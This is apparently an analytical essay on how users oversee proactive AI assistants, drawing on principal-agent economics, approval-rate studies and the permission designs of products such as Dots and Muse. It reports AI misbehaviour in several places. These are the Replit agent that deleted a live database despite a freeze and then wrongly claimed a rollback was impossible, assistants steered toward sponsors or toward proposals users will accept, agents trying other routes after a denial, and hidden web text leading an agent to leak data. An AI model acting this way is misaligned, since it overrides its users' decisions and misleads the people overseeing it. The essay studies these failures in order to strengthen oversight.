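| 0.1 | 0.7 | 81% | 66.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 36% | 94.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 81% | 86.95 | 0.45 |

The last column is the user's payoff minus what they would get if the assistant had the final say, with E and *e* unchanged. It equals E·*e*·(1 − α)·B, because overruling the assistant helps only when both sides know what the plans are worth and prefer different ones.

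The user has the same formal authority in every row. But in the second row, where they rarely look into anything, the right to overrule is worth only 2.7, so they would do almost as well by giving it away.

The bottom two rows show when it is sensible to approve proposals without examining them. Raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 adds 18.5 to the user's payoff if α is 0.7, but only 7.25 if α is 0.95. If the extra checking takes time worth 10, it is worthwhile when α is 0.7 but not when α is 0.95. A user who approves nearly everything may be lazy, or may have judged correctly that the assistant's goals are close to their own.

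The model assumes, in the user's favor, that an informed user can choose any plan, including one the assistant never mentioned. Being informed helps a user less when they can only accept or refuse the assistant's offer.

The other assumption is that the plan the assistant ranks highest is never worse for the user than doing nothing. Suppose instead that 70% of its proposals are exactly what the user wants, with a value of 100 each, and the other 30% each do harm worth L. Approving blindly is then worth 70 − 0.3L per proposal on average, which is negative once L exceeds about 233. If 95% of the proposals are right, the average is negative only once L exceeds 1,900. Blind approval, like a veto window, is therefore better suited to archiving newsletters than to buying non-refundable tickets, even if the same assistant handles both.

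Aghion and Tirole consider this kind of risk in a footnote. Even an uninformed boss can use the right to refuse by approving a project only after the subordinate has shown that it isn't the harmful one. This requires "hard" information, which the boss can verify without effort. The assistant could provide the airline's own page of refund terms, but its word that the ticket is refundable wouldn't be enough.

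### Overload, urgency and reputation

Bosses often know too little because they have too many decisions to make. Suppose a user can properly examine three proposals a day. If the assistant makes five, the user can examine 60% of them (E = 0.6). If it makes thirty, the user can examine only 10% (E = 0.1), and the assistant's real authority rises from 36% to 81% even though its permissions haven't changed.

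The user may still prefer thirty proposals to five, because at the payoffs in the table thirty are worth about 2,000 in total, compared with 426 for five. In Aghion and Tirole's model of companies, the best firm size similarly always leaves the boss overloaded, partly because subordinates look harder for good projects when they know the boss has no time to interfere.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the boss starts checking only after the proposal arrives, and each day spent checking loses a day's profit. The boss checks less carefully when the opportunity expires sooner, and approves without looking if α is high enough. A user who hears that one seat is left on the 6:45 will probably approve the booking without checking it either.

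Aghion and Tirole add that a subordinate with a self-serving project might deliberately propose it late, so a late proposal could be a reason to examine it more closely. In the flight case, a record of when the assistant found the clash would help the user tell whether the assistant found it late or waited to report it.

A subordinate can also gain by keeping the boss uninformed. Suppose each side gets a fraction α of its full benefit from the other's favourite project. If the boss is informed, the boss's favourite goes ahead, which gives the subordinate 70% of the full benefit when α is 0.7. If the boss is uninformed, the subordinate gets the full benefit whenever they have something to propose, which is 90% of the time, so they lose by giving explanations that make checking easier. When α is 0.95, they gain by explaining. An assistant that badly needs checking may therefore also gain the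 most from writing a vague summary.

Even a well-informed boss sometimes approves a project they dislike. In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy start from the observation that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the subordinate has authority only as long as the boss allows it. A boss's promise not to interfere is believable only if the boss would lose more than they gained by breaking it. Suppose overruling a manager would save the boss $30,000 today, but the manager would then stop looking for projects that bring in $5,000 a month. After seven months the boss would be worse off (ignoring interest), so it may be better to approve the project and keep a reputation for backing people.

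Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who overrules subordinates only in important matters. They distinguish this from rubber-stamping because the boss knows what the subordinates propose and could have stopped it. The two would look the same in a log of approvals.

### Replacing the subordinate with an assistant

A subordinate's favourite project differs from the boss's because it brings the subordinate some private benefit, such as perks, new skills, a chance to show their ability, or a lighter workload. An assistant's training and its provider's business can similarly lead it to favour a different project from the user's, even though it has no career.

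If a developer trained an assistant by counting each accepted proposal as a success, the assistant would learn to make proposals that users accept, which aren't always the ones that serve them best. This is especially likely if users rarely check. Suppose informed users would choose 70% of the old version's proposals and 95% of a new version's, and that users accept any proposal they don't examine. If users examine 60% of proposals, the new version raises the acceptance rate from 82% to 97%. If they examine 10%, the rate rises only from 97% to 99.5%. Users who rarely check let bad proposals through and also give the developer a much weaker signal that the new version is better, which makes bad proposals harder to train away.

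The provider's revenue can influence proposals even without such training. In the experiments with sponsored books and flights, instructions alone made many models favour the seller's option. A provider can change those instructions overnight, while the user's trust is based on months of earlier proposals. If a new sponsorship deal lowers α from 0.95 to 0.7, a user who still examines one proposal in ten moves from the last row of the table to the second, and may not notice.

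The comparison with an employee works less well for initiative. In Aghion and Tirole's model, employees search less if the boss is likely to overrule them, because their expected reward for finding a project is (1 − E)·*b*, where *b* is their private benefit. They expect 40% of *b* at E = 0.6 and 90% at E = 0.1, so a boss who checks less gets more proposals. In the flight example, though, this effect would have to be very strong for the user to benefit from knowing less. With α at 0.7, raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 would leave the user worse off only if it cut the assistant's chance of finding a proposal from 90% to below about 24% (again ignoring the effort of checking).

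Close checking doesn't always discourage employees. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) gives the example of Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box before approving one. The designers often said his interventions motivated them. In the paper's model, the employee looks for an idea, and the boss then investigates whether it is any good.

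Suppose four in five of an employee's ideas would each gain them 10, and the fifth would fail and lose them 5. If the boss approves everything without checking, an idea is worth 7 to the employee on average. If the boss finds and rejects the failures, the average rises to 8, so the employee has more reason to look for ideas. But if the boss approves the failures and rejects one good idea in four to save money, the average falls to 5. Checking motivates employees when the rejected ideas would, on average, have hurt them too.

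An assistant doesn't get discouraged the way an employee does, and its developer largely sets how hard it searches. A refusal may even have too little effect on it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent denied permission to delete a file with one command could reasonably try another.

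An assistant that learns from its user's answers and treats every refusal as a sign of unwanted help will gradually propose less to a demanding user, much like a discouraged employee whose ideas keep getting turned down. A company might also spend less on computing for proposals that users mostly reject. But developers can avoid these problems, for instance by letting users say whether they refused because of the timing, the particular flight or the whole idea. The economists' main argument for bosses to check less is therefore much weaker for an assistant's user. The remaining reason to check less is the time and attention that checking takes.

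### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through without reading, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe.

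The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. If users refuse only the bad proposals that they examine, and examine proposals at random, then

approval rate = 1 − E·(1 − α).

A user who examines 10% of the proposals from an assistant that is right 70% of the time can have the same 97% approval rate as a user who examines 60% of the proposals from an assistant that is right 95% of the time.

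| Out of 1,000 proposals | Inattentive user, weaker assistant | Attentive user, better assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad proposals | 300 | 50 |
| Bad proposals refused | 30 | 30 |
| Proposals approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad proposals approved | 270 | 20 |

Both assistants act only with approval, so both are safe in the first sense. But the first user ends up with 270 outcomes they would have rejected if they had looked properly, and the second user ends up with 20.

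Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission requests. If people reject only what they have examined, they must have examined at least 39% of the plans, but they may have examined as few as 3% of the permission requests. Users may also reject a plan because they want one step changed, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone. It does show that users' habit of approving commands doesn't extend to everything the agent asks them to approve.

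Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss should keep authority over decisions the boss is already well informed about. Most people know what they want a program to do better than they know what a particular command will do to their files, so their approval of a plan probably carries more information than their approval of a command.

### How many bad proposals people catch

Planting bad proposals measures attention more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests.

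These people weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they were probably less careful than ordinary users. The decline over a session may also partly reflect who reached the later requests, since people who approve everything get through more of them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing a switch from manual approval to automated review. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, nevertheless agreed that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe.

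The testers' 13.6% can't simply be combined with the 97% approval rate. If ordinary users also examined a random 13.6% of requests, refusing 3% of all requests would mean that they would reject 22% of all commands if they read them (0.03 / 0.136). That seems too high for routine coding. More likely, users are more attentive on their own projects, or they pick out suspicious-looking commands to read.

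People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions. Eleven of these actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and the assistant had added the other seven on its own initiative.

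Participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions but only 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. The other five unrequested actions, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages, each got 11 or 12 approvals. People were clearly reading the requests, even though they spent an average of about eight seconds on each.

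It is harder to say how many of the approvals were mistakes, because Yan counts every unrequested action as overreach. A proactive assistant is supposed to suggest things nobody asked for, and some people may have been glad of the call to the airport. The experiment shows that people can tell a requested action from an unrequested one, at least over 18 decisions, but not whether they would still do so after several hundred or whether they approved the additions that were good for them.

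The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but the wording probably helped. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a coding agent often asks the user to approve a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging or losing files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 (some reports are in both groups) the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Because these are all reports of accidents, they can't show how often approval works.

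Sometimes a single request can't give the user enough information to judge it, however it is worded. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action. "Cancel the 3:10 flight?" is a sensible request if the assistant has already booked the 6:45, but not if the 6:45 is full. The same paper cites research in which few people read the permission screens of phone apps, and people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. Attackers could exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would wear out a user with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

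### People who check and still miss the problem

Paying attention isn't enough if the user checks the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", meaning that it broke one of the requirements but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told all participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

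Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Skill seemed to help, since beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

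The time people spent on a task was a much better indication of whether they had resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it overstates how much longer they spent checking. They also spent a larger share of their time without typing on the tasks they got right (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A developer who measured oversight by counting clicks could easily mistake that time for inattention.

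A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If this holds more widely, it would be a problem for good assistants, because the long runs of correct proposals that make them useful would also make people less careful.

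In Aghion and Tirole's model, even perfectly rational people behave similarly. The gain from a small increase in E is proportional to 1 − α·*e*, so the user gains less from checking a better assistant. With *e* at 0.9, that quantity falls from 0.37 to 0.145 as α rises from 0.7 to 0.95. The user then reasonably spends less time checking, and a larger share of the remaining mistakes gets through. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how much harm those mistakes do.

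### Approving less and interrupting more

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.)

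Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but the figures would also fit less flattering explanations. Someone who has switched off approvals can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so the interruption rate could rise even if they paid less attention overall. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who dislike working this way may give up long before their 750th session.

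The reasons for interrupting are also mixed. In about 32% of cases, people interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

Watching and interrupting works best when the user can undo what the assistant has already done. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, though this is based on Claude's own reading of the records. Software is also unusually easy to test. But interrupting an assistant just after it has paid for a non-refundable ticket is too late to get the money back.

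### Data that would separate trust from inattention

A company can't tell from the approval rate alone why its users keep saying yes. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and recommend against treating it as a stable preference. Several other measurements would help distinguish fatigue from preference.

| Measurement | Good proposals, attentive users | Inattentive users |
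| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of ordinary proposals | High | High |
| Approval of planted bad proposals | Low | High |
| Approval of the same bad proposal after a long run of requests | Still low | High, and perhaps higher |
| Approved proposals that users reject when they see all the facts | Few | Many, unless the assistant is very good |

A company can measure E fairly directly by planting mistaken proposals. The assistant could occasionally suggest a flight that lands after the user's next appointment, then cancel the change if the user approved it. In ten such tests, the attentive user from the earlier example would catch about six mistakes, and the inattentive user about one. Users should agree to the tests in advance. Each test takes some of their time, so a company would do better to give a few tests to each of many users. The planted mistakes also have to resemble real ones, because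 people who notice an absurd flight time may still miss a fare that is $40 too high.

Audits measure the quality of the proposals users approved. The company could pick some at random, show users the alternatives and the relevant facts a day later, and ask whether they would still say yes. In the earlier example, the inattentive user would change their mind on about 28% of approvals (270 of 970) and the attentive user on about 2%. Some people will stand by their choice regardless, so the true share of mistaken approvals would probably be higher than the audit shows.

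A very short response time can show that a user approved a message without reading it, since nobody reads 40 words in half a second. A long response time is not good evidence of careful reading, because a user who answers after ten minutes may have been doing something else.

A low refusal rate also needs careful interpretation. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often a boss overrules a subordinate, but warn that subordinates don't propose projects they expect the boss to reject. Similarly, an assistant that has learned its user's tastes may have few proposals refused because it has stopped making ones they dislike. It may be serving them well, or it may have stopped mentioning cheaper flights with a stopover after a single refusal. A company should therefore also check which options the assistant no longer offers.

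## Permission rules in current assistants

A user's approval can protect them only if the assistant has to ask for it. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two of the proactive assistants on sale in late 2026, ask before some actions and take others on their own. Users can partly choose which actions need approval. How well they are protected depends on whether the software around the model blocks those actions until they approve or the model has only learned to ask first.

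### From ChatGPT agent and Pulse to Dots and Muse

OpenAI released delegated action and initiative as separate products before combining them. ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, used its own virtual computer to carry out tasks users assigned, such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company trained the model to ask permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. For some critical tasks, including sending emails, the user had to watch the agent work.

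Pulse, which followed later that year, had initiative instead. Once a day it used a user's chats, feedback and connected apps, such as Gmail and Google Calendar, to produce updates that nobody had requested. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo gave the examples of following up on a project and reminding someone about a commitment. Pulse could have pointed out the clash between the meeting and the flight, but the user would have had to change the ticket or ask another tool to do it.

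Dots and Muse, both launched in September 2026, can raise a matter and then act on it. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and can make unprompted suggestions based on what it remembers from earlier conversations, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. A dot can browse the web on a separate cloud computer, and OpenAI's plugins give it access to over 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. The dot chooses the two options, but the user decides between them, and the dot then pulls up the order and waits for approval before placing it.

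Neither assistant needs much prompting to start. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) reports that notifications began arriving after a quick setup, with no further input. Ortiz had been sceptical of such agents but was persuaded by what the dot detected.

### What they may do without asking

A blank cell in this table means that the default is unclear.

| Action | Dots | Muse | Who can change the default |
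| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading email | Allowed once the user connects the account | Allowed once the user grants read access | The user |
| Drafting an email | | | |
| Sending an email | | Asks first | Muse users can withhold the power to send |
| Signing in to a website with a saved password | Asks first, then stays signed in | | |
| Buying something | Asks first | Asks first | |
| Changing a password | Left to the user | | Nobody, for Dots |
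| Deleting an email or file | | | |

The blanks in the last row matter because a deletion can be harder to undo than a purchase. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* cites sending an email and buying something as examples of "sensitive" actions that Muse asks permission to take. A user can't tell from those examples whether Muse would also ask before emptying a folder.

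Users can tighten some of the defaults. In Dots, they can use Custom Rules to require approval for a particular action or block it. An Activity View shows a dot's current work, which the user can stop or redirect. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible business customers get Dots unless their administrator opts out.

The defaults will probably loosen. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it expected to keep adjusting how much user oversight it required, to make the agent more useful. A dot's purchases currently go through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint. But Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this over time.

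### Instructed and enforced limits

A developer can leave decisions to the user by training or instructing the model to ask first. The model can still act without asking, so the user depends on it to follow the rule every time. The developer can instead withhold something the model needs to act, such as a password or a means of payment, until a separate program has received the user's approval.

ChatGPT agent was restricted by both its training and its access. On a shopping site where the user had logged in, it stopped before paying mainly because of its training. But its connections to apps such as Gmail were read-only. To act on one of those apps' websites, it needed the user to take over the browser and log in, and it never saw the password. This barrier was strongest on the first visit, because cookies could keep the agent signed in afterwards.

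Meta put a separate system called Sentinel between its personal AI agent, Muse, and everything outside it. When Muse proposes sending an email, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's promise that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and adds that Muse can't see its user's passwords or payment methods.

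This should make the check hard for Muse to skip, but the check can still be wrong. Tom's Guide describes Sentinel as a second AI agent, so it presumably has to judge which actions are harmless enough to allow. A simple program that held every email until the user tapped a button would avoid such errors, but it would ask for approval of every reply to a colleague as urgently as for a message to the whole company.

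Dots also combine the two methods. They use read-only tools for unprompted background research, so a dot that finds the flight clash this way can't change the booking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts. The limit on spending is very firm, because Wallet gives the dot a payment token instead of the card number, and a language model can't supply its user's fingerprint.

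However, it applies only to purchases made through Wallet. If a dot is signed in to a shop that has the user's card on file, the shop would probably accept an order without involving Wallet. The user would then depend on the dot's training, the separate check and any Custom Rule they had written. An enforced limit keeps a decision with the user only if it covers every way of reaching the same result.

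### An instruction that failed

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database. Lecture slides from UT Austin quote the agent as writing afterwards, "I destroyed months of your work in seconds." It also told him that a rollback was impossible, but restoring the data worked.

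Lemkin's rule was an instruction that nothing enforced. According to the slides, the model could ignore the freeze, and a single credential gave it access to both the test and live systems. No human saw the exact database change before it ran, and the only record of what happened was the agent's own account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by promising to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which would protect the data whether or not the agent follows instructions. One incident can't show how often agents ignore a request to check first, but it shows how much damage a single lapse can do when the agent holds the credentials.

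UT Austin's slides recommend tying each approval to one exact action using a digest, a short string of characters computed from the request. If anything in the request changes, so does the digest. Suppose the user approves the 6:45 flight in seat 14C for $90. If the assistant tries to buy the same seat for $240, the digests don't match and the program blocks the purchase. This would prevent many mismatches between what the user approves and what the assistant buys, because the approval would cover the seat, fare class and price. The slides also recommend checking the result independently, for example by looking up the new booking on the airline's system instead of relying on the assistant's report.

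According to the same slides, nobody is available to give approval when a program runs unattended overnight. Unless the developer has built a way for the program to stop and wait for an answer, an instruction to get approval can't work, however faithfully the model tries to follow it.

### Approvals that go stale

Circumstances can also change while an approved action waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes a scheme that keeps checking whether an agent should still have the authority it was given.

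The person or organization in charge first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. At any moment, the agent's effective authority is the part of that ceiling that current evidence and policy justify. To compare two sets of limits, A and B, Shajari writes A ⪯ B if A is no more permissive than B in any respect. Every request *q* that A permits must then also satisfy B:

{*q* : *q* ⊨ A} ⊆ {*q* : *q* ⊨ B}.

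The assistant's effective authority must never allow anything the ceiling forbids. Some sets of limits can't be ranked against each other, so a single ladder of automation levels can't represent how they relate. For example, "up to $100 on any airline" and "up to $300 on one airline" each allow a purchase that the other forbids, so replacing one with the other makes the assistant stricter in one respect and looser in another.

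Shajari's main example is an agent that trades on financial markets. Its owner has tested it in ordinary conditions and lets it trade alone. A severe market disruption then makes those tests a poor guide, even though the agent hasn't changed. The scheme can then shrink the positions the agent may take, require human approval for every trade, or limit the agent to recommendations, which removes all its authority to act but keeps its initiative.

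The agent's effective authority has a version number, called an epoch, that goes up by one whenever the authority changes. Suppose the agent gets permission for an order under epoch 41 and puts the order in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. A program that checks orders as they leave the system finds the old number, rejects the order and requires a new authorization, so the order can't go through on outdated permission.

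A user of the flight assistant could need the same protection if they approved a $90 change and then cut the assistant's travel limit to $50 before it paid. A fare increase is slightly different because it changes the purchase but not the assistant's general authority. Shajari provides an optional second version number for conditions attached to a particular action. A new fare could advance that number and invalidate the approval.

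The evidence for the scheme is limited to tests with a simulated broker. The tests cover rejecting stale orders and reducing and restoring authority, but Shajari doesn't claim that the results extend to other fields or that the scheme prevents harm in general. The guarantee also depends on how the final step works, because something can change if the program checks the epoch and pays a second later. Writing a requirement into the policy also doesn't make it enforceable. A program can check that a fare is under $100, but it can't reliably tell whether an email would embarrass the user in front of a client.

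### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Requirements that a program can't check depend on the model's judgement, which developers try to shape through training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe the behaviour they want.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what a person values. OpenAI made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Proactive assistants face such situations much of the time. For example, an assistant that has no instructions about a flight has to infer what the user would want from things like an old preference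 for aisle seats and a habit of leaving work early on Thursdays.

Under OpenAI's 2025 versions of the Model Spec, an agent working alone was supposed to stay within an agreed scope. That scope should specify what the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop unless someone renews its permission. The model was also supposed to volunteer relevant information and not to steer users towards its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing facts or by emphasizing them selectively.

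Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes an example that closely matches the distinction between initiative and decision authority. If a user asks Claude to fix a bug, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Under the constitution, Claude should also stay within what people have asked and authorized it to do. It may suggest a different way to reach the user's goal, but it shouldn't act on that suggestion unless asked.

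According to the constitution, waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask questions while it keeps working, or to make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action. In the flight example, Claude could compare fares all morning without checking in but would stop before giving up the seat on the 3:10. As in Horvitz's rule, the case for asking grows with the harm a mistake would do, but the constitution gives no numbers, and a user can't look up the threshold.

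The constitution forbids manipulating people through techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. Under its practical test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Listing the 6:45 flight first because it arrives earliest easily passes this test. Listing it first because the airline pays the company that runs the assistant would probably fail, since most assistants would prefer not to disclose that reason.

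The test works less well when the assistant withholds information. Claude should share relevant information by default, but a business that builds a product on Claude can have legitimate reasons to restrict what Claude volunteers. For example, an airline's assistant might never mention a rival's cheaper flight. That seems acceptable in the airline's own app, where people expect it, but much less acceptable in a personal assistant that is supposed to look after the user's travel.

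### Standing permissions

Approving every action separately is tedious, so most assistants let users approve a whole category in advance. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an "Always allow" option that lets the Work agent use a particular function for the rest of a session without asking again. If the function is sending email, permission given for a note to a colleague may also cover a message to a client an hour later. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, giving its coding assistant for Android developers a broad permission, such as writing files, automatically authorizes all the related sub-tools, so the user agrees to actions they may never have seen listed.

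Signing in creates a standing permission that is easy to overlook. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that when a dot asks to use a saved login, the user approves once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. The website therefore largely determines how long the permission lasts. A bank may end a session after ten minutes, while a shop may keep customers signed in for months.

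A standing permission is worthwhile when the attention it saves is worth more than the harm it allows. Suppose each request costs the user 30 cents' worth of attention, and one action in 40 would be a mistake. If the user would catch every mistake when asked, asking is worthwhile once a mistake does more than $12 of harm (0.30 × 40). If they would catch only half, the threshold rises to $24. A mistake in filing receipts would do much less harm than either figure, and a mistake in buying plane tickets much more, so a single "always allow" switch for everything an assistant does would be a poor design.

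Better permissions are narrower. Meta lets Muse's users grant read and write access separately and limit a permission to a specific task or service. Tang and colleagues propose a ledger that would also record a purpose and an expiry date. A permission such as "Accept free seat changes on this week's flights until Thursday" includes all of these, and the user can easily predict what it allows.

A provider can also replace the model that a permission was meant for. If a user lets an assistant rebook flights after six months of good suggestions, and the provider then changes the model, the permission applies to a system without that record. Under Shajari's scheme, authority doesn't automatically survive a relevant change to an agent's model, tools or memory. A consumer assistant could follow this by asking users to renew their most important permissions after a major update. If it asked them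 to renew every permission, they would probably approve the requests without reading them.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose attending the client meeting is worth $250 to the user. The assistant proposes the later flight for $90, and the user accepts. The next day, the assistant points out that the last train home will have gone and proposes a taxi for $70. The day after that, it finds that the user needs a babysitter for the evening, for $120. None of the money is refundable.

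| Request | Cost of this step | Meeting's value minus this step | Total committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight change | $90 | $160 | $90 |
| Taxi | $70 | $180 | $160 |
| Babysitter | $120 | $130 | $280 |

Each step looks worthwhile when the user compares its cost with the value of the meeting, but the whole plan loses them $30. After the first approval, careful reading wouldn't prevent the loss. Even if they learned both remaining costs on the second day, continuing would make sense, because another $190 would still secure something worth $250. The assistant has to give the full price, or its best estimate, before the first step.

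A limit on each purchase can't prevent this, because all three requests would pass a $150 limit. A program that enforced a $200 total for the trip would block the babysitter request, but the user would already have spent $160. Total limits work best if the assistant must also estimate the remaining costs when it asks for the first payment.

Permissions that are reasonable on their own can also be risky together, even when no money is involved. An assistant allowed to read private email and fill in forms on websites can copy the contents of an inbox onto a stranger's page. OpenAI warned in 2025 that hidden text on a web page could trick ChatGPT agent into sharing private data in roughly this way. A control that checks each app separately could miss the problem, because the assistant reads in one app and writes in another. A stricter program could record when the assistant opens private email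 and require approval for anything it then sends elsewhere.

### Preparation that makes refusal costly

An assistant without decision authority can still do a lot of work before it asks for approval, and much of this work is harmless. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If the user says no, they are in the same position they would have been in without the dot.

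In another, harder example from OpenAI, a dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event its user is organizing and helps rearrange the shifts. To find out who could swap, it may have to write to the volunteers. If six of them rearrange their Saturdays in response, the user can still refuse the new schedule but would have to apologize to all six. Messages meant as preparation would then have changed the situation before the user had decided anything.

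A reasonable test is whether the preparation would leave the user worse off if they refused the proposal. Filling in the airline's form without paying would not. If the assistant pays $25 to hold a seat, a user who refuses loses $25. Releasing the old seat is much worse, because the user may no longer have a flight home. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, a worse fallback makes people accept a worse proposal. An assistant's maker could apply the test by treating any preparation that makes refusal worse for the user as an action that needs its own approval.

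The read-only rule for Dots' background research satisfies most of this test, since reading a calendar or comparing fares leaves nothing for the user to undo. It doesn't help with time, because the cheap seats on the 6:45 may sell out while a dot is still researching. The rule can also prevent useful research, since the assistant may need to ask the colleague whether the meeting could move before it can tell the user whether that is an option. But even a polite question reveals that the user might want to leave early. Asking the user first interrupts them once more but lets them decide what their colleague hears.

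Stopping an assistant halfway is a weak substitute for these rules. Mistral's Work has a stop button, but Mistral AI warns that stopping is not guaranteed and that users should consider an action done once it has reached the external system. If a user presses the button while an email to a client is going out, the client may still receive it.
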